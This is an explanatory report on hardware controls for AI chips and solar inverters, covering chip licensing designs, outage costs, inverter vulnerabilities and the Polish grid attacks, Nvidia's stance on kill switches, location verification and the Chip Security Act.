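A chip would need thousands of licences a day because Petrie wants to put thousands of "security blocks" in it. Each would have its own allowance and control a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a few blocks did not receive permission, the chip's results would be wrong. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

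The main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A more ambitious aim is to resist a state that possesses the chips. Petrie also requires that nobody can exploit the blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter calculations. That requirement protects the chip's owner, and the Deye case shows why an owner would want it.

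Petrie describes a design but does not report a prototype. Other engineers have designed compact circuits for the two main parts, the random number generator and the signature check, but chip makers would have to build them into a new accelerator. That would take years, and replacing the old chips would take longer still. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware version that would use security hardware already in chips. It would be faster to introduce but easier for a well-equipped attacker to defeat.

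The paper also leaves out who decides whether to grant a licence, which is the most political part of the scheme. Petrie mentions national regulators or a group of countries acting under an agreement, possibly with several parties approving each licence.

### Foster's plan for a licensing law

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the US Congress who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and verification of the licence before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

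Foster's plan would go much further than the Chip Security Act, because a chip might not run without permission. Under the act, Commerce could settle for knowing whether a chip had been diverted. Nvidia opposes kill switches on security grounds and is unlikely to welcome the plan. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the act's measures, but that assurance covers only tracking, not licences.

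Foster has not published the bill's text, and the summary leaves the most important details open. "Connect" could refer to the internet, a data centre's network or other chips. A single check when a chip connects would be much weaker than Petrie's design, because a chip that passed might run indefinitely. If the bill requires repeated checks, it will need to specify how often they happen and what the chip does when one fails.

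### Failing on and failing off

Engineers must decide what a device does when it cannot check whether it is still authorised. It can "fail on" and keep working, as the offline Deye inverters reportedly did, or "fail off" and stop, as Petrie's chip would once its allowance ran out.

A control that fails on protects the owner from mistakes and broken connections, but anyone can escape it by unplugging a cable. Owners can also escape it unintentionally, by never connecting their equipment. In the forum thread where solarken passed on the owners' reports, another participant replied that they did not think any of their customers had connected a Sol-Ark inverter to the internet, because customers did not seem to care about that feature.

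Failing off closes this escape route but also makes everyone else depend on the licensing service. An honest data centre would have to keep obtaining licences for as long as it used its chips, even if nobody ever suspected it of wrongdoing. If the authority lost every copy of its signing keys, all the chips would stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to prevent this.

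It would be hard to justify making inverters switch off when they lose their internet connection. A household can be offline for weeks without endangering anyone, and a widespread internet outage could take a lot of solar power off the grid at once. The case is stronger for AI chips, because the people the control is aimed at have a clear incentive to disconnect them. That supports stopping a disconnected chip eventually, but it doesn't settle how soon.

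### When renewal fails for longer than the licence lasts

The length of a licence matters a great deal, and Petrie suggests making it long enough, for example days, for people to restore a lost connection.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each. A licence lasts 72 hours at full use, and the operator tops up every chip's allowance to 72 hours once a day, with the renewals spread evenly around the clock. The licensing service then fails for five days, or 120 hours.

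At first nothing happens. A chip that was just about to renew has 48 hours left, while one that has just renewed has 72. The first chips therefore stop after two days, and by the end of the third day all of them have stopped. The time that each chip loses is

*downtime = length of the outage − allowance left when it began*

which averages 120 − 60 = 60 hours. The data centre loses 600,000 chip-hours, or $1.2 million if it rents out each chip for $2 an hour. A training run that needs every chip fares worse than the average, because it has to stop when the first chips do and loses 72 hours.

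The operator could reduce the disruption by cutting the load early, because the allowance counts operations and so lasts longer when a chip does less work. If the operator cut the load to 40 percent in the first hour, even the chips with only 48 hours left at full speed would last all 120 hours. The data centre would do less work in total than if it had run at full speed until the chips stopped, but it could keep its most important services running throughout. To choose this, the operator would need to know on the first morning that the outage would last five days.

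A power cut during the outage would be much more damaging. Petrie's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so if the data centre loses power for ten minutes in the tenth hour, all 10,000 chips restart without permission to work. They stay off for about 110 hours instead of an average of 60, and it makes no difference whether their licences were meant to last three days or three months. Even without a power cut, restarting a faulty server during the outage would disable its chips until the outage ended.

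The operator could not stockpile licences for such an emergency either, because each licence has to match a random number that the chip generates at the time.

When the service returns, it has to clear a backlog of 10 million licences for this data centre alone. Normally it would issue them over a day, at about 116 a second. Getting every chip running within an hour would take nearly 2,800 a second. If the service also supplied a million other chips and could sign only at its usual speed, the last ones would wait another day.

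Petrie's emergency plan is to send the numbers and licences by satellite link or on physical storage devices. At 16 bytes each, the 10 million random numbers come to 160 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. The plan would work if only the network had failed, but not if the signing system had broken down, so the authority would also need a second signing centre that shared no equipment or software with the first.

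### Grace periods, notice and appeal

An automatic two-day grace period, during which the chip keeps running after its licence expires, would have the same effect as making the licence two days longer. It would help honest operators during an outage, but smugglers would get the same extra time because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew the licence.

The length of a licence should therefore depend on its purpose. If the purpose is to make smuggled chips less valuable, there is little reason for licences to expire quickly. Petrie's calculations assume that a chip stays in use for about five years. With monthly licences, a smuggler could use a chip for at most 30 days after the authority cut them off, or 1.6 percent of the chip's working life. In return, honest data centres could keep running through an outage of several weeks, provided that their power stayed on.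 Petrie considers a monthly period for one of the alternative types of security block.

But Petrie also has emergencies in mind, such as the discovery that a common way of training AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A month would then be far too long. A government that wanted the ability to stop AI development within days would have to accept that a technical failure could stop it just as quickly.

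A chip could also slow down at first instead of stopping. That would give the operator time to save its work and keep essential services running, but leave a smuggler with a much less useful chip. Petrie's blocks either allow an operation or halt it, so slowing the chip would require a different design or a smaller emergency allowance.

The Deye owners had no warning before the message appeared on the screen. The company then told them to contact their dealer or Deye, and explained that it could not support inverters in a country where it did not sell them. A licensing authority knows when each licence runs out, so it could easily tell the operator in advance that it did not intend to renew, and why.

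Notice is of little use without time to respond. The owner in Costa Rica waited 16 days for a code. If an appeal against the loss of a three-day licence took as long, the data centre would be shut down for almost two weeks even if it won. Its customers, who rent the chips and may not know about the dispute, would lose their service too.

A fair scheme would therefore keep issuing short licences during an appeal, unless the authority had strong evidence that someone had diverted the chips. It would also need a rule for companies that had unknowingly bought diverted chips from a reseller. These companies would be in much the same position as the people who thought they had bought a Sol-Ark inverter, though they might have thousands of chips. Deye's customers had to work out terms with the company after their power had gone off. A law such as Foster's could set the terms before the first chip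 needed a licence.

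## Attacks through legitimate channels, and how many devices they reach

Deye made the inverters that stopped working in November 2024, so it could reach them without breaking in. An outsider who takes over a manufacturer's remote channel can use it the same way. According to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. But security researchers keep finding flaws that would let outsiders in, and in December 2025 attackers used remote maintenance connections to damage equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland.

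### The AP Systems flaw

Jakkaru, a small security company in Kassel, Germany, examined the EZ1-M, a microinverter from the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems that Anker also sells under its own name. The EZ1-M reports to AP Systems' cloud service and receives firmware updates from it. Jakkaru found that the service did not properly check who was connecting, so an outsider could pose as a customer's inverter and then misuse the update system. In a demonstration, the company gained complete control of an inverter, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters*.

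Jakkaru counted about 100,000 vulnerable inverters online and suspected that the flaw also affected other AP Systems products, including home batteries. An attacker could have switched off many inverters at once, damaged them or used them to get into home networks. Neither pv magazine nor Heise's *APsystems* mentions anyone doing so.

Jakkaru told AP Systems about the flaw in November 2025. AP Systems took until the end of February 2026 to change and test its systems, and Jakkaru published its findings on 4 March. AP Systems says that each device now has its own credentials. Before the fix, owners depended on nobody else finding the flaw. A public warning would have given them the chance to disconnect their inverters, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

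AI is making such flaws easier to find. Jakkaru used Google's Gemini Pro to interpret the firmware. Marlon Starkloff, Jakkaru's managing director, estimates that compromising the inverters took one hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. This is one person's estimate for one product. Starkloff also expects AI to let people with little technical knowledge cause serious damage.

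The flaw was a much greater danger to the owners than to the grid, because the EZ1-M is small. The lowest published estimate of the power an attacker would need to control to disrupt Europe's grid is 3 gigawatts. To reach that, each of the 100,000 inverters would have to supply 30 kilowatts, dozens of times what a microinverter can deliver.

Manufacturers outside China have such flaws too. Heise says all inverter makers, large and small, struggle with weaknesses in their cloud systems. In early 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in solar equipment, which the manufacturers have since fixed. Just Security cites a study from the same year that found nearly 35,000 exposed solar devices from 42 vendors.

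CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, a US government advisory, describes serious flaws in inverters from the American company EG4. EG4's promise after the Deye shutdown covered only its own conduct, and the company was planning new hardware to help keep others out.

Reversemode's *A Practical Analysis of Cyber-Physical Attacks Against Solar Photovoltaic Generation in Europe* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in equipment from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, all large European manufacturers. The vulnerabilities affect tens of thousands of inverters with a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts, or roughly a megawatt each, so about 3,000 of them would make up 3 gigawatts. However, plants with inverters this large usually have professional operators, who can add barriers between the internet and the inverters.

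### What stopped in Poland, and what kept running

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather in Poland, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large power plant that also supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The main official account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. It compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

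The attackers used the connections that technicians rely on for remote maintenance to get into the substations that link the wind and solar farms to the grid. There they damaged the controllers that let regional grid operators monitor and command the farms. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. It concludes that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped, but it limits this conclusion to the period of the attack, in midwinter, when solar panels produce little.

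At the large heat and power plant, the attackers stole sensitive information before they tried to destroy the data on its computers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt, and the heat stayed on.

The public learned only in August 2026 that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They did interrupt production there. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down, but the operators responded quickly enough to keep the outage short and the heat supply running.

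Investigators took more than three months to work out that the attackers had got in through a private mobile network, which is supposed to connect an organisation's equipment without exposing it to the internet. The network was misconfigured, so any device on it could communicate with any other. CERT Polska found the same mistake at other Polish organisations and thinks it is widespread abroad. An operator can therefore keep its equipment off the public internet and still leave it accessible to outsiders.

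Experts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's FSB security service (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, another Russian group (encyclopedia entry, *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*).

A ban on Chinese inverters would not have prevented any of this. The damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms came from Hitachi and the Polish company Mikronika, and the attackers relied on ordinary weaknesses such as passwords that nobody had changed.

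The farms kept running because they could generate electricity without the remote connection. If a data centre's chips needed regular licences, however, attackers could stop them just by blocking access to the licensing service for long enough.

### How much power would an attacker need?

A European Commission spokesperson warned that a remote shutdown could cause "countrywide blackouts" (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*). The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) gives possible consequences ranging from local disruptions to lengthy blackouts. The severity depends largely on how many gigawatts the attacker controls, and published estimates of how many would be dangerous differ by a factor of three.

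The lowest figure, 3 gigawatts, comes from DNV's study for SolarPower Europe, which used computer models of the European grid. It suggests that a targeted compromise of that size could have "significant implications". The Reuters story that TechCentral republished cites unnamed experts who feared widespread disruption from 3 to 4 gigawatts. Forescout refers to earlier research in which 4.5 gigawatts was enough to lower the grid's frequency from 50 to 49 hertz, at which point the grid has to cut off some customers to protect the rest.

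Other estimates are higher. According to *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (Richtmann, 2025), experts believe it would take 6 to 10 gigawatts to seriously affect the grid. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told DW that roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough for major disruption.

The council estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters (European Solar Manufacturing Council (2025) announced the figure in a press release). An attacker would need only a small share of that:

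| Feared level | Who gives it | Share of 200 GW | Number of 5 kW home inverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | SolarPower Europe | 1.5% | 600,000 |
| 3–4 GW | Experts cited by Reuters | 1.5–2% | 600,000–800,000 |
| 4.5 GW | Forescout | 2.3% | 900,000 |
| 6–10 GW | Richtmann | 3–5% | 1.2–2 million |
| 10 GW | Podewils | 5% | 2 million |

The last column assumes that every inverter is running at full power. If clouds limited them to 40 percent of that, an attacker would need 1.5 million inverters to remove 3 gigawatts, and at night there would be no solar power to remove.

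Several of these sources have something to gain. Podewils represents manufacturers that compete with Chinese companies, and Forescout sells security products. SolarPower Europe represents the solar industry and received technical input for the DNV study from an inverter industry forum. But Podewils gives the highest threshold despite having an obvious commercial reason to raise the alarm, so lobbying cannot explain why the others are so low.

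A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check the 3-gigawatt figure. DNV put its assumptions, scenarios and detailed results in a confidential appendix because they are sensitive. This is reasonable if the appendix would help an attacker, but it means lawmakers cannot judge the figure.

The public part of the study includes one real test, from 2023, when two French nuclear plants tripped simultaneously and the grid lost 2.66 gigawatts. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, and the grid did not have to cut off any customers. If the frequency fell in proportion to the lost power, losing 4.5 gigawatts would bring it to about 49.8 hertz, and reaching 49 hertz would take a loss of around 22 gigawatts.

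The relationship is not proportional, because grid operators have limited reserves that can respond within seconds, and once those run out, each further loss does more damage. The frequency also falls faster when fewer heavy turbines are spinning. Even so, the 4.5-gigawatt estimate presumably applies to a much weaker grid than Europe's was on the day of the French failure.

DNV was more worried about voltage. Inverters can affect the voltage around them as well as supply power, and abrupt changes across many sites could trip protective equipment, which might disconnect other power stations. DNV could not say how well the grid's existing safeguards would cope, and nobody can safely test this on a real grid. So the French failure suggests that Europe can withstand simply losing about 3 gigawatts of supply, but it does not rule out serious harm from the same amount of equipment under hostile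 control.

An attacker would also have to act at many sites at once. Andreas Ulbig, a specialist in distribution grids, told DW that coordinating access to enough plants would be "tricky". That is a good reason to doubt that an outsider could succeed by breaking into plants one by one, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone who controls a manufacturer's cloud service could. Enphase needed only one day to change the settings on about 800,000 microinverters in Hawaii.

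### From shipments to remote control

Europe had 338 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024. If more than 200 of those gigawatts depend on Chinese-made inverters, the Chinese share is about 60 percent. Reuters puts China's share of Europe's inverter supply at about 70 percent (Lefkowitz and Abnett, in *EU curbs on Chinese components risk halting renewables rollout in poorer countries*). The two figures are compatible because the first covers all installed capacity and the second covers recent sales.

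DNV's shipment data supports the 200-gigawatt figure. Between 2015 and 2023, manufacturers shipped about 350 gigawatts of inverters to Europe. The Chinese brands that DNV lists shipped about 226 gigawatts of that total, including 114 from Huawei and 54 from Sungrow. Some of these inverters may since have failed or ended up in storage, but "over 200" is a fair estimate.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council exaggerates when it says that Huawei and Sungrow "already control remote access to 168 GW" in Europe. It cites DNV, but that figure is the sum of the two companies' shipments. DNV assumed that a manufacturer could reach 70 percent of its inverters, which would give about 118 GW. That is still nearly 40 times the lowest danger level.

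The press release also compares 200 gigawatts of solar power to more than 200 nuclear power plants, and then 400 gigawatts to between 150 and 200 plants. The first comparison seems to be based on capacity and the second on annual output, which for solar panels is much lower than their capacity suggests.

Western manufacturers also control enough equipment to be dangerous. SolarPower Europe counts more than a dozen companies, Western and non-Western, that each control well over 3 gigawatts. The German manufacturer SMA shipped 30 gigawatts, so DNV's 70 percent assumption would give it access to 21 gigawatts. An outsider who broke into SMA's systems could do as much harm as one who broke into a Chinese company's.

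The two kinds of company differ more if the manufacturer itself is the threat. DNV expects existing EU rules to lower most of the risks posed by outside attackers from high to medium. It expects the risk to stay high where a manufacturer cooperates with a hostile government, because better passwords and encryption do not keep out a company that already has legitimate access.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

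The AP Systems flaw illustrates an argument that Nvidia made about its own products in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips do not have kill switches and should never have them. It argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be "a gift to hackers", because whoever gained control of it could use it against everyone who owned such a chip.

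Nvidia calls a mandatory hardware shut-off a "single point of failure". Good security works in layers, so an attacker who gets past one safeguard still faces others. The shut-off would create a weakness that customers could neither remove nor guard against. Nvidia compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, whose back door relied on key escrow, in which the government kept a way to obtain the encryption keys. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws and that the scheme created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and damaged public confidence.

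The Clipper chip fits less well as an example than Nvidia suggests. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, but it did not let criminals listen in. The Clipper chip also threatened privacy, whereas the main danger of a kill switch is that a chip stops working. The strongest parallel is the loss of confidence, because foreign customers who suspect that a chip has an American kill switch may buy other chips even if nobody ever uses the switch.

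One reply to Nvidia is that it is already a single point of failure, with or without a kill switch. The H100 checks its firmware for Nvidia's signature, so anyone who controlled the signing key could approve firmware that made the chip slow down or stop. Any company that can update its products is also a single point of failure.

Nvidia could answer that signing firmware does not install it. A data centre's operator normally decides when to update its chips and can test new firmware on a few of them first. Nvidia's post approves of monitoring, bug reports and timely patches if they happen "with the user's knowledge and consent". Its objection is therefore to remote control that the owner cannot refuse. The AP Systems inverters show why consent matters, because their update channel was meant for maintenance but outsiders could have used it without the owners' consent.

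Another reply is that a feature that only reports information gives an attacker no way to command the chip, so someone who broke into a location-checking service might learn where chips were but could not switch them off. Nvidia's post barely addresses this case, but it does reject "spyware", and legally required reporting would fail its test of consent even if it could not harm the chip.

So the danger of a single point of failure depends on what the system can do. Theft of a key and failure of the service have very different effects:

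| Mechanism | If someone steals the signing key or breaks into the service | If the service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | They may learn where chips are or falsify the records | Chips keep working, but the regulator cannot locate them |
| Remote off-command | They can stop every chip that receives the command | Chips keep working, but the regulator cannot stop them |
| Offline licence | They can license smuggled chips but cannot directly stop honest owners' chips | All chips stop once their allowances run out |
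| Firmware updates | They can approve harmful firmware but still have to get it installed | Chips keep working without new repairs |

Nvidia's warning applies best to the remote off-command. A stolen licensing key would still be hard to recover from. Petrie's design fixes the matching public key in the circuit, so the authority could not replace it in existing chips and would have to either tolerate the forged licences or withdraw the chips.

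### What happens when the chips stop

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If too much generation goes offline, the frequency starts to fall within seconds, and even people who don't own solar panels can lose power. Computing has no comparable chain reaction. If 10,000 chips stop in one data centre, the chips in other data centres keep running.

The harm from stopping chips depends on what they were doing. A developer training a model loses time and money but can usually resume from the last saved copy. A company using the chips to answer customers has to find other chips immediately or suspend the service. Nvidia points out that its GPUs also work in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could endanger lives. Lawmakers could avoid much of this danger by restricting the controls to large data centre accelerators, which are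 the main focus of export policy.

But AI chips do have one direct link to the grid, because they use so much electricity. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world's stock of AI chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million H100 chips. At full power, the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double that figure, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

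That comes to about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If 2.3 million of them on the same grid stopped at once, demand would fall by about 3 gigawatts. A sudden loss of demand also unbalances a grid, but it raises the frequency instead of lowering it. There may not yet be a single grid with that many chips under one control, but the number is growing quickly.

How a mechanism stops the chips therefore affects the neighbours as well as the owner. A remote off-command could stop all the chips in the same second. Licences with staggered renewal times would run out over a day or so, giving power stations time to adjust. A law that allows someone to disable chips in large numbers should require the chips to slow down gradually.

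### How far one key could reach

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Such figures are estimates because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI says most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, although it is most confident in those for Nvidia.

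Huawei accounts for about a third of the inverters shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023, and all the Chinese brands in DNV's list together account for a little under two-thirds. Nvidia alone has about as large a share of the world's AI computing power as these brands together have of Europe's inverters. The European worry is that several companies might obey one government, but with AI chips, one company's signing keys could be enough to reach a similar share of computing power.

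A new mechanism would not reach all these chips at first, because older ones would lack it. But the stock of chips turns over much faster than the stock of solar equipment. World capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose this continues, Nvidia keeps a 60 percent share, and every new Nvidia chip has the mechanism. After seven months, half of the world's capacity would be new, and the mechanism would cover 30 percent of the total, rising to 45 percent after 14 months and more than half after 21.

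The Chip Security Act would reach fewer chips, since it applies only to exported ones. A law requiring operating licences for all advanced chips, as Bill Foster proposes, could reach more than Nvidia's share, since chips from AMD, Google and Amazon would presumably need licences too. If one authority signed all the licences, its key would cover most of the world's AI computing power outside China.

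Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This gives attackers a few very valuable targets, but professional security teams protect most of the chips. An attacker with Nvidia's signing key would still have to get harmful firmware past those teams, whereas the owners of 600,000 home inverters would probably never notice an update.

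That protection depends on the owner's right to refuse an update. Microsoft can delay a firmware update that looks suspicious, but it could not delay the expiry of a licence.

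## Checking where AI chips are

Of the features researchers have proposed for governing AI chips, location checks give outsiders the least power over the owner and are the closest to general use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign cloud companies to use a tool that shows where their chips are. Three days later, the Chip Security Act, which could legally require such checks, received the last approval needed for its inclusion in the annual defence bill.

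### What the delay of a signal proves

A location check measures how long a chip takes to send a signed reply to a message from a server in a known place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied this method to the problem of chip smuggling.

The speed of light in empty space gives a looser limit than necessary, because internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, where light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so

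*greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A reply after 1 millisecond therefore places the chip within 100 kilometres of the server, provided that the signal travelled by fibre.

Real networks are slower because cables take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Suppose a chip is 40 kilometres from the server, the cable between them is 70 kilometres long, and the equipment adds 1.3 milliseconds. The signal takes 0.7 milliseconds to travel through the cable and back, so the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds and shows only that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

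These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, points out that congestion changes from moment to moment, so a check that allows for a fixed delay will raise false alarms. The server can reduce the problem by sending many requests and using the fastest reply.

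A loose limit is often good enough. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a signal would need 13 milliseconds for the round trip even in empty space. If a chip said to be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere farther north. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, and a data centre might not manage that even if it is where its operator says it is.

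Satellite navigation is unreliable for locating AI chips because its signals cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. The figure comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fibre and back, so to be that accurate, the check would have to account for nearly all the delay that the network and the chip add.

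Supporters of location checks report lower accuracy than CSET. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* cites a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites about 50 miles. These figures are compatible with CSET's, which describes the best case.

The Foundation for American Innovation thinks 60 miles is precise enough to identify a chip's country almost every time, which is too optimistic for small countries and border regions. Even a 20-mile radius around the centre of Singapore covers nearly the whole country and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. Confusing those two places would rarely matter for export controls, but it would matter if northern Vietnam were confused with southern China.

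The method would be cheap. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and the 100 to 500 servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips used rented Google servers, so the network might not need its own machines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. At those prices, the largest server network would cost about as much each year as 250 to 350 smuggled chips.

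### What timing cannot show

A location check does not show who is using a chip. A company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every check because it has not moved. The November 2026 rule on remote rental addresses this through export licences instead.

A location check also doesn't work on a chip that is switched off. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, but it may also be in storage or have lost its network connection, so someone has to go and look.

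The result also depends on the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the key, and a signed reply would then no longer prove which device sent it. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

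Location checks work best against ordinary smugglers, who want to move chips quickly and cheaply. They are less reliable against a state with a good laboratory.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool began as a way to find faults. Nvidia described the tool's components when it made the service generally available in May 2026.

The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent is not part of the chip. It can read information about the machine but cannot change its settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check this.

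The agent collects telemetry on power, temperature, errors, network links and how busy each GPU is. It also records which drivers and firmware the machine is running. Operators have good reason to want this information, because an overheating chip or a faulty cable can slow down a job that uses thousands of chips.

The telemetry goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. There, the operator can view all its GPUs on a dashboard, set up alerts and download reports. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

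The last part is attestation. The agent gets measurements of the GPU's configuration, signed with credentials stored on the chip, and sends them to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. The limit comes from the service rather than the chips, since the H100 can sign statements about itself and researchers have already used one to demonstrate location checks.

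A valid attestation shows that a chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but not where it is. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" by where the operator enrolled them. Nvidia mentioned no timing servers in its May description, and in November it did not explain how the tool establishes location. If the tool relies on locations that operators enter, a dishonest operator could enter a false one.

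### From optional monitoring to export audits

When Nvidia first announced the service in December 2025, it described the software as "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and promised higher uptime and better use of energy. It said the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations" and that its GPUs had no kill switches, back doors or hardware tracking technology. The announcement was about maintenance and did not mention export controls.

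Nvidia had already confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. In the May description, the service was free and now included attestation, but it was still presented as a tool for operators. Nvidia's documentation also describes it as a way to monitor inventory, integrity and health.

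On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. They could use the tool for a new purpose, verifying the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not expect the software to be enough.

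The tool covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs at the time. That is a large trial, but by 2025 the biggest AI developers were using that many chips to train a single model. Nvidia did not say how many of its GPUs were in use, so nobody can calculate the exact share that the tool covered.

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip models it would cover, or what would happen to a neocloud that refused. According to Voltgrid News, the company also did not specify whether BIS would receive any data outside audits. The choice of models matters most for security, because a requirement that included Hopper chips would cover many machines for which the service offers no attestation.

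Nvidia announced the programme shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But Faisal reports that at the hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

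Some customers may readily accept the tool if it lets them keep buying chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

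### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can change its own policy at any time, whereas the Chip Security Act would create a legal duty. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A House committee later approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Lawmakers have made the bill more flexible since they introduced it. An August 2025 amendment would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the House effort, offered a newer text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Like the version a House committee passed in March, it would require only a reliable way to detect illegal diversion.

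Most of the duties fall on the Commerce Secretary:

| Time after enactment | What the Secretary must or may do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| One year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism for covered chips sent abroad |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need improvement |
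| Up to two years after an assessment | May require improved mechanisms |

If the bill became law in late December 2026, the basic requirement would apply by December 2027, but improved mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this schedule far too slow and notes that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. But the dates are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

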